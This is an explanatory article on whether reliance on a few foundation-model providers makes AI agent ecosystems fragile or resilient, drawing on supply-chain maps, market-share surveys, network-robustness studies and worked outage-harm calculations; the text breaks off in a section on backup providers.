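# Does provider concentration make AI agent ecosystems more fragile or more resilient?

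## What does it mean for AI agents to depend on a few providers?

An AI agent is a system that plans and acts through tools with limited human direction. It is built on a foundation model, which is a large general-purpose model such as GPT, Claude or Gemini. An agent with access to the accounts can pay a wrong refund that a chatbot could only suggest to a clerk. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents. The criteria for inclusion included having write access to a computer and being able to reliably make at least three tool calls on its own from a general statement of the task.

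Most AI agents involve more than one company. The firm that sells an agent usually rents the model from a foundation model provider, a company that trains or serves the general-purpose models agents run on. It also relies on tool providers, the organisations that supply or host the services and software agents use to fetch data and act. The agent ecosystem consists of agents and the models, tools, hosts and software they depend on. Provider concentration is the degree to which agents depend on a few suppliers at a given layer of that ecosystem. A hub is a supplier on which an unusually large share of the ecosystem depends.

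### One task, from the application to the chips

Suppose a wholesaler's finance department asks an agent to check an invoice against the delivery record and schedule the payment if the two match. Staff make the request through an application. A coordinating layer, which engineers call the control plane, is inside or beside the application. According to Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, this layer controls the order of the steps, what each agent is allowed to access, and what happens when a step fails.

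The application sends the invoice and the instructions to a model, either by calling the provider directly or through a gateway, which is software that routes requests among several model providers. The model probably responds first by requesting a tool that looks up the delivery. That request goes to a tool server, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the widely used standard for connecting agents to external tools and data. The tool server relies on software libraries, packages of ready-made code that many other products also use, and it may run on one of a small set of hosting services. When the delivery record comes back, the model compares it with the invoice and makes a second tool call, this time to the payment system. All of this runs on computers rented from cloud providers, which depend in turn on chips. Rival model providers may well rent from the same cloud provider.

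A fault at any of these layers can stop the payment or send it to the wrong place, and the wholesaler may have a contract only with the seller of the application. Sellers differ in how much they control, as in the three products that Staufer and colleagues compare. OpenAI controls both the model and the surrounding software of its ChatGPT Agent. HubSpot, which sells business software, orchestrates its Breeze agents but runs them only on OpenAI's models. Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, has direct access to the environment where the agent works. None of the three companies has much control over what external tools do.

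### Concentration, monoculture and control

Provider concentration often occurs alongside monoculture and is easily confused with it. Monoculture means that many systems share the same component or design, whoever supplies it. If ten thousand companies each run their own copy of the same free software library, no supplier can switch it off, but a flaw in the code is present in every copy. Concentration can also occur without monoculture, since one provider could serve half of all agents with a dozen very different models.

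The other condition is centralised control, where one party can change or withdraw a service for everybody. A company that reaches a model through an API, the interface by which one program calls another over a network, gets whatever the provider is serving that day. One update from the provider can therefore break every customer's agents, or repair them. If a company instead downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer publishes, it keeps its copy whatever the developer does afterwards.

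The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Splitting a dominant provider in two would halve the largest hub but would not reduce monoculture if both successors kept serving the same model. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) make a similar distinction in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. Their "single-model" risk arises when many services adopt one model and its errors appear across hiring, lending and content moderation. Their "multi-model" risk arises when different models, trained on similar data or with similar architectures, fail together. Engineers would call the second a common-cause failure, in which one event makes several supposedly separate systems fail together. It can happen as easily in a market with many suppliers as in a market with three.

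### Two views of the same hubs

Four measurable properties determine how fragile or resilient an ecosystem is: how often failures occur, how many agents fail at once, how long recovery takes, and whether anybody notices. An ecosystem can do well on one and badly on another. Recovery may mean waiting for the provider or switching the work to a backup supplier, which is called failover. For a security flaw, the equivalent of recovery time is the exposure window, the time a system stays vulnerable after the flaw is known. Whether anybody notices depends on the kind of failure. In an availability failure, a service stops, slows or is withdrawn, and its users generally find out soon. In an integrity failure, the service keeps answering but its answers or actions are wrong or corrupted, and an agent may go on acting on them for some time.

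Those who think concentration makes the ecosystem fragile worry most about how many agents can fail together. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a study of how insurers might cover agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) attribute more than 80% of deployments to three foundation model providers and regard the resulting correlated losses as a serious risk. On this view, a customer can choose its application carefully, train its staff and test everything, yet still fail along with thousands of others because of a fault several layers below the application. Outages are one cause of such shared failures, and Staufer and colleagues also name price changes and safety regressions, which are updates that leave a model less safe than its predecessor.

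The opposing view is that a few large providers are more reliable than many small ones. A large provider can pay for spare capacity and a full-time security team, and it can fix a flaw once for all its customers, whereas a fragmented field would contain many weaker suppliers that fail more often and patch at different speeds. Diversity also adds connections between unlike systems, and those connections can fail. The Index offers some support for this view. Staufer and colleagues note that evaluators can concentrate their effort when there are only a handful of models to understand, and they found the fullest safety reporting among the large AI companies. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only product with public information in all eight of their safety categories, while Manus and Moonshot AI had it in one. But these categories measure disclosure, and a company that documents its safeguards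 thoroughly can still have bad outages.

### Measuring concentration

The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of squared market shares. It runs from near 0, when supply is dispersed, to 1, when there is a single supplier. Take four suppliers with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent:

HHI = 0.40² + 0.30² + 0.20² + 0.10² = 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30

If the shares are shares of agents, the index is the probability that two agents picked at random have the same supplier, which is 30% here. Its reciprocal, 1/0.30, is about 3.3, so this market is as concentrated as one with 3.3 equal suppliers. Squaring the shares gives the big firms most of the weight. The largest supplier here contributes more than half of the index and the smallest contributes a thirtieth. If the two largest merged, the index would rise to 0.54.

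The HHI doesn't measure how often suppliers fail or whether they run on the same cloud. Its value also depends on what the shares are based on, which varies widely across the available figures.

### A map of the supply chain

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, tried to chart the ties between organisations across all the layers. They started with 36 foundation model providers and searched Google month by month for news of each one's partnerships, deals and investments from November 2022 to October 2026, which produced more than 13,000 documents. They then ran a language model over each document twice to extract pairs of organisations and the relationship between them, such as who supplies or invests in whom. After cleaning, the network had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 ties. The researchers checked 50 extracted relationships by hand against their sources.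 Forty-five were right in every field, one had the wrong status, and four had sources that could no longer be checked.

Google has the most ties (1,345), followed by NVIDIA (1,163), Microsoft (1,031), OpenAI (981), Anthropic (771) and Amazon (522). Google also ranks first on betweenness, which measures how often an organisation lies on the shortest path between two others. OpenAI leads on PageRank, which gives extra credit for ties to well-connected organisations, and NVIDIA has the most organisations within two steps downstream of it. The chipmaker TSMC leads on a fifth measure, which ranks suppliers by how far upstream they sit, and most of the familiar names are missing from the top of that ranking.

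To measure concentration, Cen and colleagues used only established ties between companies and computed several statistics for different parts of the network. The Gini coefficient in the table is 0 when every company has the same number of ties and 1 when one company has them all.

| Slice of the network | Companies | Gini | Ties held by top 10% | HHI | 1/HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 3,677 | 0.835 | 80.0% | 0.020 | 51.0 |
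| Investment | 2,020 | 0.780 | 72.8% | 0.012 | 83.1 |
| Provision of goods and services | 1,705 | 0.831 | 79.2% | 0.025 | 39.7 |
| Compute and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 85.5% | 0.054 | 18.4 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 71.1% | 0.026 | 38.2 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 84.6% | 0.036 | 27.6 |

Compute and hardware is the most concentrated layer, followed by models. The researchers sorted the network into clusters of companies that deal mostly with one another, then counted each company's ties outside its own cluster. In compute, NVIDIA has 165 such ties, far more than AMD, which is second with 48. In models, three companies have roughly similar reach, with 213 ties for OpenAI, 177 for Google and 168 for Anthropic. These counts include only ties recorded in public documents.

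The HHI of 0.036 for models is not comparable with the 0.30 in the worked example. Cen and colleagues warn that their edges count relationships, not revenue, so a small pilot scheme can carry as much weight as a contract worth billions, and that weighting by revenue would probably show more concentration. The 1,204 companies in the models slice also include buyers, not just sellers. The map can still be used to rank the layers by concentration, though that ranking is skewed towards companies close to the 36 providers with which the search began.

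The paper concludes from upward drifts in the Gini coefficient, the share of the top 10% and 1/HHI that concentration is rising. The first two support this conclusion, but a rising 1/HHI means a more even spread. All three can rise together because, as hundreds of small newcomers arrive, the "top 10%" includes more companies and their joint share grows, while each large company's share shrinks. The size of the largest single company is more relevant to how many agents one failure can reach.

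### Who supplies the models

Measured by spending, the market looks much more concentrated. The most recent count, Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), puts Anthropic at 55% of what enterprises spend on model APIs, OpenAI at 31% and Google at 9%. A year earlier the figures were 40%, 27% and 21%. These shares imply that the HHI rose from about 0.28 to about 0.41, which is equivalent to fewer than two and a half equal suppliers. In coding, where agents are most developed, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex take $24 billion of a $34 billion market, as Rojas (2026) reports from the same research in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*. Menlo, which is an investor in Anthropic, combined a survey of nearly 400 American enterprise decision-makers with its own analysis of the market.

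Another venture-capital firm found a different leader. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* gives OpenAI about 56% of enterprise spending on models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*, a16z polled 100 executives at very large companies and is an investor in OpenAI. Each firm therefore put the company it had backed in first place. The difference need not reflect bias, because the a16z survey is the earlier of the two, its respondents come from bigger companies, and it too found Anthropic gaining quickly. The two firms hardly differ on concentration. The shares that a16z's respondents expected for 2026 (53% for OpenAI, 18% each for Anthropic and Google) give an HHI of about 0.35.

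Spending is an imperfect measure of how much work agents do, because models differ so much in price. Menlo Ventures finds that open-source models account for 4% of spending but 19% of usage. If the big laboratories split the remaining usage in the same proportions as spending, the HHI by usage is roughly 0.3, which is well below the 0.41 for spending but still high. Menlo also reports that agents account for 80% of tokens, the small chunks of text that models process, on OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models. But OpenRouter is one channel among many, and Menlo marks it in the report with the same asterisk as Anthropic.

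Customer counts are even harder to use. Ramp, a platform for corporate cards and bill payments, sees what its own clients buy. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that 43.8% of American businesses in its data paid Anthropic in August 2026, and Marshall quotes Ramp's figure for OpenAI as 39.8%. A firm can pay both, so these figures are not market shares and can't be used to calculate an HHI. Kharazian, in *Anthropic's breakout month*, found that 16% paid both, up from 8% a year before. A company with two suppliers could use one as a backup for the other. But its engineers may simply prefer one model and its sales team the other, in which case neither team has a backup.

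The control plane, the layer of platforms for running agents, looks less settled than the model layer. Marshall reports that in a VentureBeat survey from August 2026, 33% of the 162 enterprises that named a primary platform chose OpenAI's, 24% Google's and 11% Anthropic's. This is weak evidence about any one company, because the respondents selected themselves and the leader keeps changing, with Anthropic ahead in June and Microsoft in July. But it shows that a provider's share of model spending can be a poor guide to its share of the control plane.

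These surveys all count buyers, whereas Staufer and colleagues' Index examines 30 agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Nearly all of them depend on three model families: GPT, Claude and Gemini. Only the frontier laboratories and Chinese developers ran their own models. Twenty of the 30 agents supported MCP, so they shared a way of reaching tools as well as a source of models. The Index counts products, not traffic, and leaves out specialised agents, so smaller systems may look different. Nine of the 30 agents let users choose among models from different providers. That choice does not guarantee failover, which needs a second supplier already connected and prompts that work on both models, and the researchers recorded only whether the choice existed.

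## Why would a network with a few hubs be fragile?

The argument that hubs make a network fragile comes from network science, which treats systems as nodes joined by links. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compares two computer-generated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In the even network, links join nodes at random, so most nodes have roughly four links. The hub network was grown one node at a time, and each new node was more likely to link to nodes that already had many links. This produces what physicists call a scale-free network, which has a few hubs and a large majority of nodes with very few links.

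They then removed nodes, in some runs at random to imitate accidents, and in others starting with the best connected to imitate an informed attack. As nodes disappeared, they measured the average distance between two nodes, counted in links, and the size of the largest cluster, which is the biggest group of nodes that can still reach one another.

Random failures had almost no effect on the hub network. Removing 5% of its nodes at random didn't change the average distance between nodes, because a random pick nearly always lands on a minor node that few routes pass through. Removing the best-connected 5% instead doubled that distance, and removing 18% broke the network into small pieces. The even network, in which no node mattered much more than the rest, responded about the same way to random failures as to targeted attacks, and the researchers put its breaking point at 28% of nodes removed.

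Maps of real networks gave more extreme results. On a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, each a separately run network, randomly removing 2.5% of the nodes had no effect on the average distance between nodes. Removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled that distance, and removing the best-connected 3% or so broke the map into disconnected pieces. A sample of 325,729 web pages broke up in the same way when the best-connected 6.7% were removed.

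Researchers describe such networks as "robust yet fragile". Most nodes hardly matter, so a random failure is usually harmless. But losing a few particular nodes can do great damage, which makes the network vulnerable to anyone who can find them.

Even partial knowledge of which nodes are hubs makes a network much easier to break up. In *Stability and topology of scale-free networks under attack and defense strategies*, Gallos, Cohen and colleagues (2005) varied how well an attacker could identify the hubs. An attacker striking at random had to destroy practically the whole network to break it up. If each strike had a one-in-five chance of hitting a node among the best-connected 1%, destroying about 25% of the nodes was enough, and with perfect knowledge of the hubs, about 7%. The hubs among AI providers are publicly known, so an attacker would not need to search for them.

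### The same test on networks of agents

*Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* (Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues, 2026) repeated the removal experiment on a real population of AI agents. It used 39,924 agents from Moltbook, a social platform where all the users are agents, and linked them by who commented on whose posts. The table shows what share of its original size the largest cluster kept after each round of removals.

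| Agents removed | At random | Most commented-on first | Widest commenters first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 98% | 75% |
| 5% | 94% | 73% | 59% |
| 10% | 86% | 64% | 45% |
| 20% | 78% | 49% | 15% |

When agents were removed at random, the network lost few others. Removing the 1% of agents that commented on the most others did far more harm, shrinking the cluster by a quarter.

A hub can also do damage while it is still running. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents that met in pairs and tried to agree on one of two words. The agents' choices followed behaviour that earlier research had extracted from four language models, among them GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Once a population had settled on one word, the researchers planted agents that always used the other, and looked for the smallest number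 that would switch the whole population to that word at least half the time. On the network with the strongest hubs, the median number needed was 3% of agents when they were placed at the hubs, 16% at random positions and 35% at the least connected positions.

The hub effect appears among AI agents, at least where the links run from one agent to another. When a busy commenter disappears from Moltbook, a chain of conversation breaks, but the other agents keep working. Provider concentration instead involves the link between an agent and the company whose model it runs on.

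### Agents and providers as two layers

*The critical effect of dependency groups on the function of networks* (2010) distinguishes two kinds of links between nodes. Connectivity links let nodes work together as a network, while dependency links tie the failure of one node to the failure of another. An agent's link to its model provider is a dependency link because the agent loses a service if the provider fails, and it may have no other way to get that service.

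*Connectivity in Interdependent Networks* (Zhang and Modiano, 2017) gives a formal two-layer model of dependency that suits agents well. Each node in the upper layer depends on one or more suppliers in the lower layer, as an Internet router depends on power stations, and it keeps working as long as at least one of its suppliers does. If the upper layer is agents and the lower layer is foundation model providers, the model describes the situation that worries critics of concentration.

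The size of the largest connected cluster is the wrong measure of damage to a network of agents and providers. It makes more sense to count the agents that stop working. Zhang and Modiano describe a network that splits in two when one particular node fails, but stays connected when that node and two others fail together. If damage is judged by whether the remaining nodes are still connected, the larger failure looks harmless.

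If 1,000 agents each depend on exactly one of ten providers, each provider in an even market serves 100 agents. In a concentrated market, the largest provider might serve 600, and the other nine an average of about 44 each.

| One provider fails | Even market | Concentrated market |
|---|---|---|
| Agents lost if it is the largest | 100 | 600 |
| Agents lost if it is one of the other nine | 100 | about 44 |
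| Average loss if all ten are equally likely to fail | 100 | 100 |
| HHI | 0.10 | 0.38 |

The average loss in the concentrated market is 0.1 × 600 + 0.9 × 44.4 = 100, the same as in the even one. This holds whatever the market shares are, because each agent has one provider and a random failure among the ten hits that provider one time in ten. Concentration changes how the losses are distributed across failures. Nine times out of ten, a random failure does less than half as much damage in the concentrated market as in the even one, but a failure aimed at the largest provider does six times as much.

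Real failures may fall somewhere between random and targeted. If a provider's chance of being the one that fails is proportional to its size, perhaps because bigger providers attract more attackers, the average loss is the HHI multiplied by the number of agents. That gives 100 agents in the even market and 378 in the concentrated one.

Adding agents doesn't reduce the proportion that can fail together. With 10,000 agents and the same market shares, a failure at the largest provider would take down 6,000. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) argues that when a fleet of agents shares a foundation model, the average loss in the worst cases stays above a fixed proportion of the fleet, however large the fleet grows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly warns that one model's faults can affect healthcare, finance and education at once.

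The "robust" half of "robust yet fragile" applies less well to AI agent ecosystems because they have so few providers. In a network of 10,000 nodes, a random failure almost never hits a hub, since there are so many other nodes. Among ten providers, it hits the biggest one 10% of the time. If three of the ten were hubs, it would hit a hub 30% of the time.

### Agents with a second supplier

In the worked example, each agent has one provider, but in Zhang and Modiano's model a node with two suppliers survives the loss of either. Market share therefore overstates the damage when some agents have a working backup. If 30% of the 600 agents on the largest provider could switch immediately, its failure would stop 420 agents instead of 600.

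Websites have a similar two-layer structure. *Analyzing Third Party Service Dependencies in Modern Web Services* (Kashaf, Sekar and Agarwal, 2020) measured it for the 100,000 most popular sites, covering three outside services: looking up a site's address, delivering its content, and confirming that its security certificate is still valid. The paper defines a provider's concentration as the number of sites that use it, and its impact as the number of sites that use it and have no alternative.

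The number of sites that use a provider can be much larger than the number that rely on it alone. Dyn, an address-lookup company that an attack disrupted in 2016, served 17 of the 100 most popular sites, but only two had no alternative. The numbers were much closer for Cloudflare, which 24% of all the sites used for address lookup and 23% relied on alone. Cloudflare protected customers against attacks by routing that traffic through its own network, which ruled out a second supplier. Overall, 89% of the sites depended critically on at least one outside provider. Critical dependence on address-lookup companies rose by 4.7 percentage points in the four years after the Dyn attack.

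Kashaf and colleagues also found dependence that a simple two-layer graph would miss. Only about 1% of the sites relied critically and directly on the lookup company DNSMadeEasy. But DigiCert, the largest certificate authority, relied on it too, and counting DigiCert's customers raised the figure to 25%. Two model providers could similarly depend on the same cloud without their customers knowing. Cen and colleagues add that the AI supply chain contains cycles, in which dependence runs through several companies and back to the first, creating a feedback loop.

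Trout and colleagues are more optimistic about AI. They say that most application developers keep hot backups, or ready-to-use connections to other providers, so one provider's failure would not take down every application built on it. They add that a provider runs several model families, which can fail in different ways. Most products in the 2025 AI Agent Index don't let users choose among providers, but a developer can keep a backup that its users never see. If most agents have a working backup, the largest provider's impact is far smaller than its share, and the hub argument is much weaker for availability failures.

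### Load shifts to the survivors

Backups create a danger of their own, because the failed provider's work has to go somewhere. Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, studied what happens when nodes have limited capacity. In their model the load on a node is the number of shortest routes that pass through it, and its capacity is its normal load plus a margin:

capacity = (1 + α) × normal load

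With α = 0.2, for example, every node has 20% to spare. When a node is lost, its routes shift to other nodes. Any node pushed beyond its capacity fails too, which shifts the routes again, and the cascade continues until every remaining node can carry its load.

When Motter and Lai removed the most heavily loaded node from a hub network of about 5,000 nodes with 20% spare capacity, more than 60% of the other nodes shut down or were cut off. Even when every node could carry double its normal load, more than 20% were lost this way. Removing a node at random rarely set off a cascade. In a network with evenly spread connections, removing any one node caused no cascade, even with only 5% spare capacity.

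They also tested the power grid of the western United States, where links are spread fairly evenly among the nodes but loads are not. Removing one heavily loaded node cut the largest connected part to less than half its size, even with 100% spare capacity. Removing the node with the most links did not have this effect. Similarly, if a few customers run most of the agent work, a provider's customer count could be a poor guide to the strain its failure would put on others.

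The two-layer example gives a rough idea of how much spare capacity providers would need. Suppose a provider with share *s* fails and all its customers move to the survivors in proportion to the survivors' size. The load on each survivor rises by *s*/(1 − *s*). In the even market, the increase is 0.1/0.9, or 11%, which a well-run provider might absorb. In the concentrated market, it is 0.6/0.4, or 150%, so the nine smaller providers would need capacity for two and a half times their normal load. With 50% to spare, they could take on 200 of the 600 displaced agents.

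What happens to the other 400 agents depends on how the surviving providers handle excess demand. In Motter and Lai's model, nodes accept all the load that reaches them and fail if it exceeds their capacity. A model provider can turn requests away, which stops those 400 agents but also stops the cascade. *Cascade control and defense in complex networks* (Motter, 2004) uses the same network model and shows that deliberately switching off lightly loaded nodes straight after the first failure could make a cascade much smaller. The nearest equivalent for a model provider would be to refuse low-priority requests early, before excess demand slows the service for everyone.

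Such cascades also require load to move from the failed provider to others. An agent without a backup provider stops working, so it adds no load elsewhere. As more agents have backups, the initial loss shrinks, but the other providers need more spare capacity.

### High-degree nodes without a fragile core

Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005) disputed the original finding in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*. They objected that counting each node's links doesn't reveal where the well-linked nodes are or what they do. To show this, they drew four small networks with exactly the same set of link counts. In one, the best-linked nodes sat in the centre, and removing them wrecked the network, as Albert and colleagues would expect. In another, modelled on the backbone of an American academic network, the best-linked nodes sat at the edge, where each gathered traffic from many slow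 connections. The core consisted of routers with few but fast links. Removing a well-linked node from this network cut off only its own low-bandwidth users.

The engineered network could also carry over 100 times as much traffic as the hub-centred one. Even after substantial damage, it outperformed the intact hub-centred network. Doyle and colleagues explain that the real Internet resembles the engineered design for physical and economic reasons. A router can process only so much data per second, so it can serve many slow links or a few fast ones. Long-distance links are expensive, so operators build as few as they can. Neither constraint applies to networks grown by chance on a computer.

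This objection makes it harder to infer fragility from a map of business ties. On the map by Cen and colleagues, a company's number of ties can't show whether its failure would stop others from operating.

The engineered network is a less reassuring example for foundation model providers. When one of its edge nodes failed, the users who depended on it were cut off, but the damage was small because they accounted for little of the traffic. The users who depend on a large model provider may be more than half the ecosystem. The number of links to a provider is also not held down by the same physical limits. Doyle and colleagues note that the higher layers of the Internet are much less constrained than the cables and routers, and that web pages can link to one another almost without restriction. An API can accept connections about as freely, although the computers behind it can still run out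 of capacity.

A provider may have many data centres and be able to reroute work between them, much as the Internet sends traffic around a dead router. Losing one data centre therefore need not stop the service, although the two-layer graph shows a provider as a single node that either works or fails. Rerouting helps much less when the fault is in the model itself, or in an update that goes to every data centre. Doyle and colleagues make a similar distinction for the Internet, which tolerates parts that "fail off" by dropping out but is extremely vulnerable to parts that "fail on", such as hijacked machines that keep running and spread a worm.

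### How well protected is the hub?

In Albert and colleagues' model, an attacker can remove any node, and hubs are no harder to remove than minor nodes. But owners have good reason to look after the nodes that matter most. Gallos and colleagues mention that operators often build Internet hubs to be sturdier than other machines. As an illustration, they suppose that a university's main routers might be down a tenth as often as the computers at the ends of its network.

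Such a difference would change the result of the worked example. If each small provider fails with probability *p* in a given year and the largest with probability *q*, the expected annual loss is 10 × 100 × *p* = 1,000*p* agents in the even market and 600*q* + 400*p* in the concentrated one. The two are equal only when *q* = *p*. If the largest provider fails a tenth as often as a small one, the concentrated market's expected loss is 460*p*, less than half the even market's, although its worst single failure still stops 600 agents.

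*Computing Optimal Security Strategies for Interdependent Assets* (Letchford and Vorobeychik, 2012) models a defender who pays to protect chosen nodes in a network and an attacker who studies the defences before picking the most rewarding target. Damage can then spread from the target to its neighbours. In simulations, a network with hubs suffered practically the same losses as one with evenly spread links, because the defender concentrated protection on the hubs. The hub network did clearly worse only when protection was too expensive for the defender to guard even the important nodes.

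That result depends on a single defender who cares about losses anywhere in the network. A model provider bears its own losses and perhaps pays some compensation, but its customers bear most of the losses from an outage, so it may spend less on protection than would be best for the ecosystem as a whole. It may still spend far more than any small provider could. The argument that hubs make a network fragile assumes that a hub is no better protected than the nodes it replaced, which none of these network models proves.

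## Are many small failures better than one large one?

Expected loss measures total agent downtime over a long period, whether or not the agents stop together. By that measure, a thousand agents down for one day is no worse than one agent down on a thousand separate days. Insurers therefore look at how often failures happen (frequency) separately from how much damage each one does (severity). Whether ten small providers are better than one large one depends on how reliable the large one is and how much worse it is when agents fail together.

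### Average harm and squared harm

Take the even market from the previous section again, with 1,000 agents, ten equal providers and no backups, and suppose each provider is down 1% of the time, independently of the others. In a second market, a single provider serves everyone and is down 0.5% of the time. The average number of agents down at any moment is:

Ten providers: 10 × 100 × 0.01 = 10

One provider: 1,000 × 0.005 = 5

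If harm is proportional to the number of agents down, the single provider halves the harm, and it would be the better choice as long as its downtime stayed below 1%.

Now suppose harm grows with the square of the number of agents down at once, so that stopping ten times as many agents does a hundred times the harm. The average of a squared number equals the number's variance, which measures how widely it varies, plus the square of its average. With ten providers, the number of failed providers has a variance of 10 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.099. Each failure stops 100 agents, so the variance in the number of stopped agents is 0.099 × 100² = 990. With a single provider, it is 1,000² × 0.005 × 0.995 = 4,975.

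Ten providers: 10² + 990 = 1,090

One provider: 5² + 4,975 = 5,000

The single provider now does almost five times worse than the ten small providers, although fewer agents are down on average. To match them, it could be down only 1,090 / 1,000,000 of the time, or about 0.11%. That is under ten hours a year, compared with 44 hours at 0.5% and 88 hours for each small provider.

The same reasoning works for other powers. If harm grows as the number down raised to the power *a*, merging *n* equal providers into one makes each failure *n*ᵃ times as harmful but leaves one source of failures where there were *n*. As long as failures are rare and independent, the merged provider breaks even when

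its downtime ÷ the small providers' downtime ≈ *n*¹⁻ᵃ

If one large provider and ten equal small ones are all down equally often, expected harm is the same under either arrangement when harm is proportional to the number of agents down. With ten providers, it is a tenth as large when harm grows with the square of that number, and a hundredth as large when it grows with the cube. If the large provider is down half as often as each small one, it causes less expected harm unless doubling the number of agents down multiplies the harm by more than about two and a half (a power of about 1.3).

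### What correlation does to the comparison

Ten providers that share a cloud, a software library or a type of chip won't fail independently. Correlation, written ρ, measures how strongly their failures coincide. It is 0 if one provider's failure has no bearing on another's and 1 if they always fail together. If each provider is down 1% of the time and the correlation is 0.3, the chance that a second provider is down while the first is down is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.99, or about 31%, compared with 1% if they failed independently.

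Correlation leaves the average at 10 agents but multiplies the variance by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ, because each provider has *n* − 1 others to coincide with. Here that is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the score for the ten providers becomes:

10² + 990 × 3.7 = 3,763

If harm grows with the square of an outage's size, the single provider now causes the same expected harm as the ten at about 0.38% downtime, instead of 0.11%. If the correlation between the ten providers' outages were above roughly 0.44, the single provider would cause less expected harm than the ten even with 0.5% downtime.

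Real markets have unequal shares, and the HHI takes care of that. If every provider is down a fraction *p* of the time and each pair has correlation ρ, then as a fraction of the harm when all agents are down, the average squared harm is

*p*² + *p*(1 − *p*) × [HHI + ρ(1 − HHI)]

The first term is negligible when failures are rare, so the result depends mainly on *p* times the bracket. Adding providers can push the HHI towards zero, but the bracket never drops below ρ. If providers fail independently, going from ten equal providers to a hundred cuts the bracket from 0.10 to 0.01. If ρ is 0.3, the same change only cuts it from 0.37 to 0.31.

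Menlo Ventures' spending figures put the HHI for model providers at about 0.41, up from 0.28 a year earlier. If agents were divided among providers in the same proportions as spending, and providers failed independently, the formula implies that failures would have to become about a third rarer to keep squared harm from rising. With a correlation of 0.3 between providers' failures, they would have to become about 15% rarer, because a merger adds less risk when providers already tend to fail together.

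Insurers face the same arithmetic when many customers can suffer a loss at once. *A Fundamental Approach to Cyber Risk Analysis* (Böhme, Laube and Riek, 2019) simulates 200 insured risks, each with a 20% chance of costing $1 million, for an expected total of $40 million. If the risks are independent, the total is rarely more than about $11 million above or below that figure. If a single common event, such as the discovery of a flaw in standard software, determines 30% of each risk's chance of loss, the expected total is still $40 million, but a loss of $100 million becomes a realistic possibility.

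### Is harm really steeper than the number of agents?

The assumption that harm grows with the square of the number of failed agents is convenient, but nobody has shown that it holds for AI agents. Harm does grow faster than the number of failed agents when the backups that normally limit the damage run out. If the agent that checks prescriptions fails at one of a town's ten pharmacies, patients can walk to another, but they can't if it fails at all ten. There are also too few people to repair many failures at once. A consultant who can help one hospital switch to manual procedures in an afternoon can't do the same for forty hospitals that afternoon.

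Large losses can also set off further losses. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could reduce GDP by several trillion dollars if it started an economic slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. They point to the months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the collapse of terrorism insurance halted construction and grounded aircraft. The multitrillion-dollar loss is their worst case and depends on how insurers and markets respond.

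A threshold may describe harm in these situations better than a square. Suppose staff can take over from any 200 agents without much difficulty, and harm begins with the 201st. With ten independent providers, at least three have to fail at once before any harm occurs, and the average number of agents beyond the threshold is about 0.012. With the single provider, which has 0.5% downtime, the average is 800 × 0.005 = 4, more than 300 times as high.

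For much of the work agents do, the total harm from an outage is proportional to the number of users affected. If an outage makes a wholesaler's agent schedule a payment an hour late, the delay harms the wholesaler no more when a law firm across town has also lost its agent. Drafting, research and most coding work can also wait.

Harm can even grow more slowly than the number of agents down. Agents increasingly deal with one another, and a buyer's agent can't complete a purchase while the seller's agent is offline. If every agent deals equally with every other, stopping 100 of 1,000 interrupts 19% of the pairings, because both sides are still working in the other 81% (0.9 × 0.9). Stopping all 1,000 interrupts every pairing, so ten outages of 100 agents each, one after another, would interrupt nearly twice as many dealings as a single complete outage, if each lasted as long as the complete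 one.

The table shows the downtime at which the single provider performs as well as the ten under each of these assumptions. In the right-hand column, failures are correlated because shared events stop all ten providers at once about 0.3% of the time. The providers' other failures are independent.

| How harm grows | Ten independent providers | Ten providers with correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| With the share of pairings interrupted | 1.9% | 1.6% |
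| In proportion to agents down | 1% | 1% |
| With the square of agents down | 0.11% | 0.38% |
| With the cube of agents down | 0.013% | 0.31% |
| Only with agents beyond the first 200 | 0.0014% | 0.30% |

If the ten small providers fail independently, the answer depends heavily on how steeply harm rises with the size of an outage, and under the steepest assumptions no real company could be reliable enough to replace them. If their failures are correlated, the most downtime a large provider could have and still match them levels off at around 0.3%, which is how often all ten go down together. So when harm is very steep, the large provider is better only if it has complete outages less often than that.

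Downtime percentages also don't show how long each outage lasts. A provider that is down 0.5% of the year might have 500 interruptions of five minutes or a single one of almost two days. An agent can usually wait five minutes and try again, but after two days the wholesaler's suppliers have stopped delivering. A large provider with many brief outages could therefore do less harm than a small one with the same downtime in one long outage.

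### Backups in parallel and tools in series

In all of these comparisons, each agent has one provider. An agent with two interchangeable providers stops only when both are down. Engineers call this a parallel arrangement. If each provider is down 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both are down 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of the time, which cuts annual downtime from 88 hours to 53 minutes.

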